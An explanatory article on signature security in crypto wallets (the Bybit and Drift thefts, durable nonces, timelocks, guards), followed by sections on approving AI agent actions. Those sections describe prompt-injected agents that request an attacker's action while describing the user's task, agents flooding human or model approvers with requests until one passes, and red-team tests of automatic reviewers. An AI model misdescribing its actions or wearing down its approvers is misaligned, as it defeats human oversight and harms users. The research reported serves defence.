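Trail of Bits describes a similar check that uses two workstations and a hardware wallet. It considers the check secure in theory but an impossible burden for users who have to repeat it for every transaction. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long it takes. If three signers need 15 minutes each and each signer's time costs $200 an hour, the check costs $150 per transaction.

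At that price, checking all 1,719 transactions that WazirX's wallet ever executed would have cost about $258,000, or roughly 0.1% of what the exchange lost in the last one. For a wallet like Bybit's, which made a transfer every two or three weeks, checking would cost a few thousand dollars a year. But a person sending 100 USDT from their own wallet would spend $50 of their time to protect $100, and few people would do that repeatedly.

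If a wallet permits delegatecalls, any signature can put its whole balance at risk, so the effort spent checking a transaction should depend on how much the wallet holds, not on the size of the payment. In the WazirX theft, the attackers obtained signatures during routine token transfers, one of them for about $500,000, and used those signatures to take $230 million.

The check also causes delays. A company may need to move money within minutes, for example to protect funds in a contract under attack, and three people on separate machines may not finish the check in time. The company can check and sign an emergency transaction in advance, but it must then guard that signature, which stops working as soon as the Safe uses its nonce for another transaction.

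## Limits that still hold after the signature

Even a validly signed transaction will fail on the blockchain if it breaks a condition that the signer, the wallet or a contract set beforehand, such as a minimum price or a weekly limit. These conditions can protect people who misread a request or never saw the real one, as long as the attacker did not write the conditions and cannot change them.

### A swap that cancels itself

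Suppose a user signs a swap of 1,000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH after a preview predicted 0.26. Other trades then move the price, and the pool would pay only 0.20. The exchange's contract stops because this is below the minimum in the calldata. Ethereum undoes the transaction's changes, so the user keeps the 1,000 USDC and loses only the network fee.

The preview promises nothing. If the pool pays 0.251 WETH, the swap goes through, because the user signed for 0.25.

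A minimum of 0.259 WETH would make many legitimate swaps fail over small price movements, and the user pays a fee for each failure. A minimum of 0.20 WETH would let a trading bot buy WETH just before the user does and sell it just after, leaving the user with as little as 0.20 WETH.

A minimum also protects less as it ages. Suppose the transaction waits two days because its fee was too low, and the price of ether halves in the meantime. The 1,000 USDC would now buy 0.52 WETH, but the signed minimum is still 0.25, so a bot could take up to 0.27 WETH. Exchanges such as Uniswap therefore also let users sign a deadline. A deadline of a few minutes is little inconvenience, since a user who misses it can sign again.

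Neither limit helps if an attacker builds the request. A phishing site can set the minimum to zero or send the WETH to its own address. A malicious contract can also ignore the minimum, so a reliable check has to run outside that contract.

### Conditions on the outcome

Stacks, a smart contract network linked to Bitcoin, builds such a check into its transactions. The signer attaches post-conditions, which state how much of an asset a given account may or must send. For a swap of 100 STX, the network's currency, they could be:

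```
the user sends exactly 100 STX
the exchange sends at least 250 tokens
mode: deny
```

In deny mode, the network cancels the transaction if it moves any asset that no condition covers. If the exchange's contract also transferred the user's other tokens, the whole transaction would fail, regardless of the contract's code.

Post-conditions cover what an account sends but not who receives it, so sending 250 tokens to an attacker would satisfy the second condition. They also apply only to assets, so a transaction that gives someone else control of a contract without moving any assets would pass.

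The website usually proposes the conditions and the wallet displays them. An attacker who controls the site can propose a condition that allows a transfer of the user's whole balance, or choose the mode that allows unlisted transfers, and the network will enforce those terms. The user's only protection is then to read the prompt, although "you will send exactly 5,000 STX" is much easier to judge than calldata.

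Either all the instructions in a Solana transaction take effect or none do, so a wallet can add an instruction that checks the resulting state and cancels the transaction if something is wrong. The Phantom wallet adds such assertions with a program called Lighthouse. It simulates the transaction and then asserts, for example, that the user's balance will not fall below the predicted amount. If the contract takes more on the real network than it did in the simulation, the assertion fails and the whole transaction is cancelled. An assertion that a token account still belongs to the user would also stop phishing transactions that use `SetAuthority` to give the account away.

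A phishing site can't weaken these assertions, because the wallet writes them. But the wallet has to add them before anyone signs, since any later change invalidates the signatures. If the simulation correctly predicts a theft and the user accepts it, the theft will still pass an assertion based on that prediction. The check also runs only once, so it doesn't stop someone with an allowance from taking the tokens in a later transaction.

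An ordinary Ethereum account makes only one call per transaction, so its wallet cannot add a check. Developers can work around this limit with contract code that compares balances before and after the call, as some MetaMask contracts do. MetaMask's "Added protection" setting also enforces the simulated result. EIP-7906, still a proposal, would let Ethereum transactions carry conditions on the changes they make to the ledger, but it would require a network upgrade.

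Even with that upgrade, whoever builds the transaction would write its conditions. At Bybit, the attackers built the transaction around the executives' signed messages and would have attached no conditions. A thief who submits a phishing permit would also leave them out. To protect these signers, the conditions have to be in the signed message or in the contract that acts on it.

### Rules in the account's own contract

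A contract account can apply rules to every transaction, whoever submits it. Safe's multisigs support guards, separate contracts that the multisig calls before and after each transaction and that can reject it. A guard can cap weekly withdrawals, allow payments only to listed addresses, or block delegatecall, the instruction that let Bybit's attackers replace the wallet's program.

At Bybit, a guard that blocked delegatecalls and capped transfers at 30,000 ETH every two weeks would have limited the thieves' first withdrawal to about 7% of the wallet's ether.

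These rules have drawbacks. A cap can block legitimate withdrawals when many customers want their money at once, as they did after the Bybit theft. A list of permitted addresses needs updating for every new recipient. A faulty guard can reject every transaction and lock the funds in the account.

The power to change a rule also needs protection. If the same signers can remove the rule with an ordinary transaction, an attacker only has to deceive them once more. The thieves who robbed the exchange Drift first took control of its settings, then lifted its withdrawal limits.

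### Signatures that don't expire

Drift runs on Solana, where signatures normally expire quickly. Each transaction includes a recent blockhash, the fingerprint of a recent block. According to Chen in *Solana multisig security*, validators accept only the latest 151 blockhashes, so a signed transaction is valid for about 60 to 90 seconds. An attacker who tricks someone into signing has to use the signature within that time.

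A durable nonce removes this limit. It is a value, stored in a special account on the ledger, that replaces the recent blockhash in the transaction. The signed transaction stays valid until someone "advances" the nonce by replacing the stored value with a new one. Solana's *Durable Nonces*, a lesson for developers, explains that the transaction must start by advancing the nonce and that the nonce account's authority (the key that controls it) must sign. The nonce advances even if the rest of the transaction fails, so the transaction can run only once, but its holder can choose when.

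The feature has legitimate uses. Solana's payments documentation gives the example of a finance chief in Tokyo and a controller in New York who can't both approve a payment within 90 seconds. Other payments need a legal review or a signature from a computer that never goes online.

Only the nonce account's authority can cancel a signature by advancing the nonce. If the attacker is that authority, a signer who realises the mistake can't cancel the signature this way.

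Chen, who works for the security company OtterSec, wrote about this danger after the Bybit theft. The article asks whether a group can sign safely if its members can't see what they are signing, and concludes that durable nonces make this impossible, because an attacker can supply a nonce account of their own. It offers a workaround for devices that show who pays the transaction's fee:

1. Check that no signer has a durable nonce account.
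2. Have the first person sign and submit a transaction for which they pay the fee.
3. Wait two minutes, so that any other signatures taken from that person expire.
4. Look for unexpected transactions on the ledger, then repeat the process with the next signer.

The workaround seems to have a gap, because a nonce account's authority has to sign the transaction but doesn't have to pay for it. Signers should therefore also check that the transaction doesn't require a stranger's signature.

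### The theft from Drift

Drift offered leveraged trading and loans. A five-member Security Council controlled its most powerful settings through a multisig, and any two members could approve a change. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reports that the timelock, the required delay between approval and execution, was set to zero.

The sequence below combines BlockSec's reconstruction with times from Four Pillars (2026), a research company, and Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026):

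| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The attackers withdraw 10 ETH from Tornado Cash, a service that hides where money came from, and use it to create a token called CVT |
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two linked to council members and two under the attackers' control |
| 27 March | Drift moves the council to a new multisig because its membership has changed |
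| 30 March | A nonce account appears for a member of the new multisig |
| 1 April, about 16:04 | Drift makes a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund |
| 1 April, about 16:05 | The attackers submit two transactions that council members had signed earlier |
| The next few minutes | The attackers change Drift's settings and make 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes |
| About 18:10 | Drift tells users to stop depositing |
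| 18:31 | Drift suspends the exchange |

The move to a new multisig on 27 March made the first set of signatures useless, but within three days the attackers again had the two approvals they needed. BlockSec suggests that the move may have helped them, since signers expect administrative requests during a handover. Blockaid's *$285M Gone* (2026) adds that four of the new multisig's five members were new.

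The two signed transactions ran about two seconds apart. The first created a proposal to make the attackers Drift's administrator and recorded one council member's approval. The second recorded another member's approval, then immediately executed the proposal.

The attackers had already given CVT an apparent price of about $1 by trading it with themselves in a pool worth about $500. As administrator, they listed it as collateral for loans, chose a price source they controlled, gave it the maximum value as collateral, and raised the thresholds of the withdrawal safeguards on five other tokens. Blockaid reports that the USDC threshold rose from 25 trillion to 500 trillion of the token's smallest units, or from $25 million to $500 million. Four Pillars found that a single transaction made all these changes. The attackers then deposited hundreds of millions of CVT and borrowed real assets against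 it.

BlockSec put the loss at $285.3 million, based on the records of the attackers' withdrawal account. Drift later counted $295.4 million in user losses. Early estimates put the stolen USDC at about $52 million to $60 million, but Drift's list has $71.4 million.

### What the signers saw

Drift has said far more about how the attackers gained its staff's trust than about how they obtained the signatures. In its first statement, Drift called the theft "a novel attack involving durable nonces" (quoted in Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). Four Pillars notes that Drift also used the phrase "transaction misrepresentation".

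Drift published further findings on 5 April, reported by The Hacker News (2026). People posing as a trading firm had approached Drift's contributors at a conference in the autumn of 2025. The group met the contributors again at other events, deposited more than $1 million of its own money on the exchange and discussed a joint product for months. Drift suspects that one contributor's computer was infected through a code project the group shared, and that another installed a malicious test version of a wallet app. The attackers deleted their chats and malware around the time of the theft.

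The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) calls these findings Drift's "full post-mortem". But neither news report says whether the two contributors were the council members who signed, or describes what those members saw. Drift's later updates don't include this information either. Its 3 June update (Drift, 2026) says that Mandiant had attributed the theft to a North Korean group it calls UNC6862. In April, Drift had named, with "medium confidence", a different North Korean group, the one that Mandiant blamed for the Radiant theft.

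Outsiders have therefore had to infer what happened at the signing stage. BlockSec concludes that the attackers used phishing or misleading requests, and Four Pillars thinks they probably disguised the transfer of control as a routine operation. Gill (2026) reports in *$280M Drift Protocol Hack Mirrors $1.5B Bybit Breach* that Ledger's Charles Guillemet also thought the signers might have believed the transactions were legitimate. BlockSec worked from Drift's timeline, blockchain records and other public research, but blockchain records don't include what a signer's screen displayed.

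The use of durable nonces suggests that the attackers couldn't sign whenever they liked, because someone who controlled both members' keys would have had little reason to collect signatures in advance. If they couldn't, the two members probably approved something themselves, and malware may have falsified what they saw, as it did at Radiant Capital.

It is also unclear how much a careful signer could have checked. Cyfrin points out that Solana had no counterpart to ERC-7730's readable descriptions or ERC-8213's standard hashes. A simulation of the second transaction before 1 April would probably have failed, because the proposal it approved did not exist yet. A signer could easily have taken the failure for a technical fault.

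### What a delay would have changed

Ordinary expiry would have made the theft harder but not impossible. The attackers could have submitted the first member's approval immediately, and the multisig would have stored it on the ledger until a second member approved. But the proposal to replace Drift's administrator would have been public during that time. Durable nonces let the attackers keep both approvals secret until about two seconds before they took control.

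A timelock would have made the proposal public even after both approvals. Blockaid recommends a delay of at least 24 hours for all administrative actions, and Four Pillars recommends 48 hours for changes to core settings. Range's *Inside the Drift exploit* says that Drift's earlier multisig had a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, and that the move on 27 March, five days before the theft, removed it.

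A delay helps only if someone notices the proposal and can cancel it. Drift suspended the exchange less than two and a half hours after the attackers took control, which would have been fast enough with a 24-hour timelock. However, a pending proposal is much harder to notice than hundreds of millions of dollars leaving an exchange, so Drift would have needed automatic alerts.

Timelocks also slow down legitimate emergency action, which is one reason Drift had a Security Council. A project can reduce this problem by letting a few people pause the exchange immediately, while still delaying every transfer of control or increase in a limit. An attacker who deceives those people can then interrupt trading but can't take the money.

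Delays and freezes elsewhere held up about 3% of the stolen money. According to Drift's recovery plan, a control on the Wormhole bridge held back two transfers worth about $5 million at the prices Drift used to calculate its loss. Drift also reports that about $3.4 million of USDC was frozen in transit.

### An automatic co-signer

Blockaid argues that its product, Cosigner, could have stopped the theft. The software holds one of a multisig's keys, simulates each transaction and signs only if the result complies with the owner's rules. Blockaid suggests two rules for Drift: reject any new administrator who is not on an approved list, and reject any transaction that raises several withdrawal limits at once. The first rule would have blocked the transfer of control. Blockaid says Cosigner usually decides within 0.3 seconds, whereas a third human signer can delay a transaction by hours.

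If Drift had added the co-signer as a sixth member and still accepted any two approvals, the two deceived members would have been enough. Blockaid's design gives the organisation an override, which attackers would also try to obtain. The software can refuse legitimate transactions. A durable nonce transaction approved today may have a different effect if it is executed in a month, so the co-signer should sign last, just before execution.

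### Restoring the expiry date

Drift said in its recovery updates that signers would use dedicated devices and verify each transaction outside the main signing interface. It also promised to use timelocks with alerts for critical changes and to ban its signers from using durable nonces.

Solana's developers are considering a network-wide ban on durable nonces. EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026) reports that the draft SIMD-0723, published on 5 November, would require a recent blockhash in every transaction. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the change would wait until a replacement is available, and users would then have about six months to switch. Two candidate replacements, Programmatic Signer and Vector, would manage long-lived approvals through programs on the blockchain. Each application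 would then have to handle cancellation itself, so a badly written application could recreate the problem.

Ordinary Ethereum transactions have never had an expiry date. Users get one only where a message or contract includes it, such as the deadline in a permit or a swap.

### Which failure each measure catches

The thefts and failed swaps involve three different problems. The signer may approve the wrong data, the ledger may change after the approval, or someone may hold the signature back and use it later. Most measures deal well with only one or two of these:

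| Measure | Wrong data signed | Changed state | Delayed use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | only if the attacker is too slow | leaves less time for changes | yes | slow or offline approvals fail |
| Minimum payout | no, if the attacker sets it | yes | partly, because it becomes outdated | some honest swaps fail |
| Outcome condition | only if it forbids the harmful effect | yes, for the effects it covers | yes, for the same effects | extra code, and some honest transactions fail |
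| Spending cap | limits the loss | limits the loss | limits the loss | large legitimate payments have to wait |
| Permitted addresses | yes, if the thief's address is not listed | no | only if the address has left the list | every new recipient needs approval |
| Contract guard | yes, for actions it forbids | only if it checks the result | only if it checks the date | a bug can lock the account |
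| Independent co-signer | yes, if its rules cover the action | only if it checks just before execution | yes, if it signs last | reliance on a service, and false refusals |
| Timelock | yes, if someone notices and cancels | no, and it leaves more time for changes | gives a chance to cancel | slower emergency action |

For a person swapping tokens, a minimum payout and a short deadline take almost no effort to set and protect against the most likely problem, a price change. They do little for a treasury whose signers might approve the wrong data. A treasury is better off with a cap and a list of permitted addresses in its own contract, and a timelock on changes to either. Attackers who deceive enough signers can then take no more than the cap, and only if they also control a listed address. If they try to remove the rules, the timelock gives the owners a day or more to respond.

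## Showing a person exactly what an AI agent is about to do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that can send an email, pay a bill or delete a file. Some of these actions are as hard to undo as a payment on a blockchain. Many agents therefore ask for approval first, as a wallet does. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs.

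In many of these products, the agent writes the description that the approver reads, so the approver has to trust the party requesting approval. Text that an attacker has planted in web pages, emails or documents may redirect even an honest agent, which could then request one action and describe another. Bybit's executives similarly relied on a page that came from the same website as the false request.

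*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) adapts the old rule "what you see is what you sign" to agents. It requires software outside the agent's control to generate a description from the action itself and show it on a display the agent cannot alter. The person's approval must be valid only for that action. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) presents a working system of this kind, called Agent Step-Up (ASU).

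### One payment, from request to execution

ASU places a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and its tools. The gateway holds the tools' passwords and keys, so the agent can act only by sending requests to the gateway.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to pay a printer's invoice for $240. The agent sends the gateway a call and a comment (the values here are invented):

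```
tool          send_payment
account       PRINTER-4471
amount        240.00
currency      USD
memo          Invoice 1093
explanation   Paying the printer's invoice, as you asked
```

The gateway first reduces the call to a standard record. It has a list of the arguments each tool accepts and their types, and it rejects calls with any other argument. It also writes equivalent values in the same way, for example by putting email addresses in lower case. Then it adds the kind of effect (here "pay"), all the recipients, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues call this record an "effect descriptor", but unlike an ERC-7730 descriptor, it describes a single action.

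The gateway hashes the record and checks its rules, which can allow the action, refuse it or require approval. By default, the gateway requires approval when a user's actions within ten minutes total more than $200, so this payment needs it. The agent receives only a reference number.

Next, the gateway writes an approval card from the record and shows it on a web page that the manager opens on a phone. In simplified form, the card says:

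```
PAY 240.00 USD to "PRINTER-4471"
Risk notes    first payment to this account
Arguments     account "PRINTER-4471", amount 240.00,
              currency "USD", memo "Invoice 1093"
Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED)   [closed]
```

The card's title lists every recipient. Argument names appear in their own section so that nobody mistakes them for the card's labels, and the gateway makes invisible characters visible. The agent's explanation is in a closed box at the bottom.

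If the manager approves, the phone signs with a passkey, a type of key that people normally use to log in to websites. With SHA-256 as the hash function, the calculation is:

```
digest    = SHA-256(record)
challenge = SHA-256(version label, digest, approval number, nonce,
                    digest of any standing permission)
```

The phone signs the challenge together with the address of the gateway's page. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt that anyone with the manager's public key can verify.

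Finally, the agent repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and makes the payment from its stored record. If the agent sends different arguments, their digest doesn't match and the gateway rejects the request.

Each step has a counterpart in a wallet:

| Step in ASU | Wallet counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard record | transaction fields and calldata, or typed data | the gateway's operator defines the format for each tool |
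| Card written from the record | clear signing | the card is a web page on a phone |
| Passkey signature over the digest | signature over the transaction's hash | the passkey software does not display what it signs |
| Execution of the stored record, once | execution of the signed bytes, once per nonce | one gateway enforces this instead of a whole network |

If a redirected agent had entered a thief's account number, the card would have shown that number. The manager would still have had to compare it with the invoice, just as the shop's customer has to compare an address.

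### Where the parallel with wallets is weaker

Unlike a hardware wallet with clear signing, a passkey signs without displaying anything, so the manager relies on the gateway's page to show the matching card. Someone who took over that page could show one payment and get a signature for another, as the attackers did with Safe's website. The agent can't do this in ASU, because it has no access to the page.

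Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that the gateway executes an action only if the person approved exactly that action. The proof assumes that the page behaves as designed, that the person decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, and that only the owner can register the first passkey. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

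An agent's actions can also be harder to decode than transactions. A payment tool has a few well-defined arguments, but coding agents mostly run shell commands, which are short instructions to the operating system that can start any program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in `setup.py` to run.

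Weng built a prototype that decodes such commands and asks for approval if it finds a danger or can't tell what the command does. It let through 10% of 1,330 known misuses of ordinary tools. The misuses it let through all involved tools on its trusted list. It also marked 87% of 28,798 everyday commands as impossible to inspect, mostly because they used tools not on the list. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more misuses through. A card written from the true action is therefore much more practical for payments and emails than for a programmer's command line.

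Even an exact record of an action may not determine its effect. Suppose a person approves an email to a mailing list, and someone adds an outsider to the list before the agent sends it. The arguments are the same, but the message reaches more people. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested 1,377 actions that agents proposed in environments that could change in this way. When the approval covered only the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended with a broader and unsafe effect. The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, let no unsafe effects through in the test. Like transaction simulation with an enforced outcome, it does a trial run, asks the person to approve the predicted effects and checks them again just before execution.

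### Forged descriptions and changes after approval

Kodathala and colleagues ran several approval designs on the same gateway to measure what the card adds. They used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat that includes malicious instructions meant to divert the agent. In 609 task-attack combinations, the agent claimed to be doing what the user had asked while requesting the attacker's action.

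The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description and 3% of the time with the card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

The approver in this comparison was a program that checked the whole card against the card the task should have produced. Kodathala and colleagues call this approver an upper bound, since no person is that thorough. They also simulated an approver who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is on the screen. Against that approver, the attack succeeded 54% of the time with or without the card. Removing the explanation reduced the success rate to 5%. A designer who expects hurried users therefore has a good reason to leave out the agent's text.

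A card that shows only part of the record is also weaker. Some banks ask customers to confirm just the payee and the amount of a transfer. In the tests, a card limited to those two fields let through 20% of attacks, while the full card let through 6%. The shorter card hid details such as the text of an email, much as an ERC-7730 descriptor can hide a field. These figures come from a simulated approver who notices most differences but misses some at rates the researchers chose. The agent in this test also described its actions honestly.

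Binding the approval to the exact action gave the clearest result. Four of the scripted attacks changed or reused an action after the person approved it. They succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole run or session. None succeeded against ASU, because the gateway is designed to ignore whatever the agent sends after the approval.

Many existing tools lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for building or connecting agents, and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed someone to change the action after approval. Developers can add their own protection, so products built with these packages may be safer than the audit suggests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already uses narrow approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, a user who overrules a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer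 permits only a single retry of the exact action refused.

### Language models as approvers

That automatic reviewer is itself a language model. According to OpenAI, it is a separate Codex agent that judges requests to act outside the sandbox, a restricted area in which the main agent can work freely. OpenAI reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced a similar change for most subscribers to its coding agent.

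Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers. Each model read the user's original request and then either the agent's description of an action or the gateway's card. The test cases were 23 attacks and 11 "near misses", harmless requests that might look suspicious, such as a large payment the user had ordered. The researchers asked each model each question four times.

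| | Agent's description | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Attacks refused, weakest and strongest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | 0% | 16% |

In one case, the action included a recipient the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved it from the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. The description left out the information they needed, so a more capable model would have done no better.

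Most of the false refusals came from a flaw in the test. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled messages with placeholders such as `<report placeholder>`. The card showed the placeholder, and the models reasonably objected to sending it in place of a report. The models gave this reason for 88 of the 103 false refusals. Without those, the false refusal rate would have been about 2%. The models would still have caught 92% of attacks if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, so the flaw doesn't explain the improvement on attacks.

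Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of each model's 34 decisions, so these models evidently relied on the trusted fields. They scored lowest, at 88%, when the agent had replaced a requested detail with a plausible alternative.

The models' task was easier than what many real reviewers face. Each decision concerned one action, and the user's request stated clearly what should happen. The researchers also wrote the 23 attacks in advance, so the test doesn't show how the models would perform against an attacker who kept revising a request until it passed. The safety company Apollo Research ran a test closer to that when it attacked Anthropic's reviewer over two weeks. After Anthropic made improvements, the reviewer still missed 7% of the attacks.

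### Floods of requests and the second device

An agent that fails to get approval can ask again. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that made up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, it always got at least one approved. ASU's default limits allow one open request per session and six calls per minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With limits in force, the agent still got at least one harmful request approved in 45% to 60% of sessions.

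A simple calculation shows why limits help so little. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 20% of harmful requests, which is one of the error rates the simulation assumes. The chance of at least one mistake is then:

```
30 requests:   1 − 0.8^30 = 99.9%
 3 requests:   1 − 0.8^3  = 48.8%
```

Locking the agent out after one refusal would lower the figure to 20%, but every mistaken refusal would then stop an honest agent's work. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven packages for floods of requests, and found no limit in any of them. In five of the seven, an agent could open 20 requests in a single turn.

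Honest agents can also overwhelm their users with approval prompts. A single programming task can produce dozens, according to Wang and colleagues. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the actions had run under automatic approval. Some users turn this setting on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

Asking a person to approve fewer actions helps only if the remaining prompts cover the dangerous ones. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who becomes more careless with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Under the narrower policy, most successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. Which policy does better depends on how quickly the approver is assumed to tire, so the small difference is weak evidence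 for either.

Kodathala and colleagues found that the phone added nothing measurable when they compared ASU with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer and required no signature. The results were identical in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 comparisons from the scripted attacks. The other three differed only because ASU offered to approve similar requests in future and the simpler version did not.

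This result reflects the researchers' choice to give the attacker control of the agent but never of the computer's display. In the Radiant Capital theft, malware on the signers' computers falsified such a display. A card on a separate phone would stay accurate in that situation, and the phone also produces the signature that others can verify later. For a person whose computer has no malware, a trusted confirmation window there may be enough.

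### The Verifiable Action Card for browser agents

Some agents operate a web browser, where they click buttons and fill in forms while logged in as the user. They have no tidy list of tools and arguments, and the web page supplies the labels on its own buttons. A label can be as misleading as the name of a function in a hostile smart contract. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, built an approval system for this setting in September 2026. It has five components:

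1. **Origin labels.** The browser marks each piece of text that the model reads as coming either from the user or from the page.
2. **A record of the true action.** Before the agent submits a form, the browser reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself and ignores the button's label.
3. **A card outside the page.** The browser shows the record in its own window frame, which the page cannot change, and makes "Deny" the default.
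4. **A risk rating.** Fixed rules compare the recipient and amount with the user's instruction. The rating is high if the user never mentioned them, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something.
5. **A check at dispatch.** When the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops the request if they differ.

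The second and third components correspond to clear signing on a trusted display, and the fifth is a form of binding. The fourth has no close counterpart in most wallets, because a wallet rarely has a record of what its owner intended to do. An agent starts with a written instruction, so the software can compare the action with it.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card in 24 scenarios, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks, using five language models:

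| Confirmation before submitting | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Verifiable Action Card without origin labels | 0% | 77% |

The ordinary prompt stopped almost no attacks, while the card stopped all of them and hardly reduced the number of completed tasks. Removing the origin labels made no difference to security, so the protection came from the other components. Only two of the five models ran the full set of scenarios. The other three ran part of it once, in an earlier pilot.

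A simple rule simulated the approver in these tests. With the card, it refused every action that the software had rated as high-risk and approved the rest. The 0% therefore shows that the rating caught every attack in this set, so an approver who always obeyed it would stop them all. The browser could have achieved the same result by blocking high-risk actions without asking anyone. With the ordinary prompt, the simulated approver looked only for alarming words in the label, so a harmless-looking label was certain to deceive it. Irshad and colleagues describe the two approvers as identical, but the comparison between 72% and 0% depends partly on their different rules.

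The legitimate tasks may also have been unusually easy to rate correctly. The software wrongly blocked none of them, but the user had typically named the recipient and amount, or the form needed neither. A real user might write "email Sarah the report" and expect the agent to find her address. The rule checks whether the instruction contains the address or its domain, so it would probably rate that email as high-risk.

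### What people do with an accurate prompt

Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Irshad and colleagues tested human approvers, though both groups call for such a study. The best available evidence on how people respond comes from plainer prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

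Most testers in this experiment approved a dangerous command even though the prompt displayed it accurately. Some may not have understood it, since shell commands are harder to read than a payment card. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was testing a product it wanted to promote. But the decline over a session fits the research on habituation, and Anthropic's customers approve 97% of prompts in their own work, although most of those prompts are probably harmless.

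People did better in experiments where bad requests were common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to look closely. They approved 55.0% of unsafe actions when shown a short description and 43.3% when shown the exact arguments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as the agent worked approved 40% of those that exceeded its task.

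ASU would interrupt people much less often than a coding agent that asks about every command. It asked for approval an average of 0.75 times per harmless AgentDojo task. People might read a rare card about a payment more carefully than their fiftieth shell command of the day, but these studies used simulated approvers, so they couldn't test this.

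## Approving sequences of agent actions and setting standing limits

An agent can take a series of permitted steps that together do something its user has forbidden. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A note from one supplier contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, copies the full invoice rows into report.csv, and asks permission to send that file to the auditor.

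An approval card written from the exact action would accurately show a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. The problem is the file's content, which the agent put together several steps earlier.

Kodathala and colleagues list a simpler version of the problem, in which an agent splits a large payment into several that each stay below the approval threshold. Their gateway, ASU, applies its $200 threshold to the total of all actions within ten minutes, but an agent can spread its payments over a longer period. If no other limit applied, it could send $200 every ten minutes, or $28,800 a day, without asking anyone.

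### A card that includes the earlier steps

In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues tested an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL). Software outside the agent's control records each tool call with its real arguments and effects, and tracks which files the agent made from which sources. If the agent builds a file from three others, the software assumes the new file may contain material from all three. This can overstate what the file contains, but it keeps sensitive sources in the record.

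For the invoice request, the screen looks roughly like this:

```
Your instruction    summary totals only
Earlier steps       selected raw invoice rows
                    wrote them to report.csv
Pending action      send report.csv to the approved auditor
Combined effect     the auditor receives a file built from
                    raw invoice rows
```

The screen doesn't call the action forbidden. The user compares the combined effect with the instruction and can open the recorded events behind it.

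The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and divided them among four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
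| The same facts, arranged by CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. There is weaker evidence that CCL's arrangement helped. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with it and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference could be anything from 19.7 percentage points in CCL's favour to 3.8 points against it. When a violation depended on several linked steps, where a summary ought to help most, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

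The test also assumed that the combined effect shown on the screen was correct. A confidently worded but wrong summary might lead people to approve something they would otherwise have questioned, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study of this risk.

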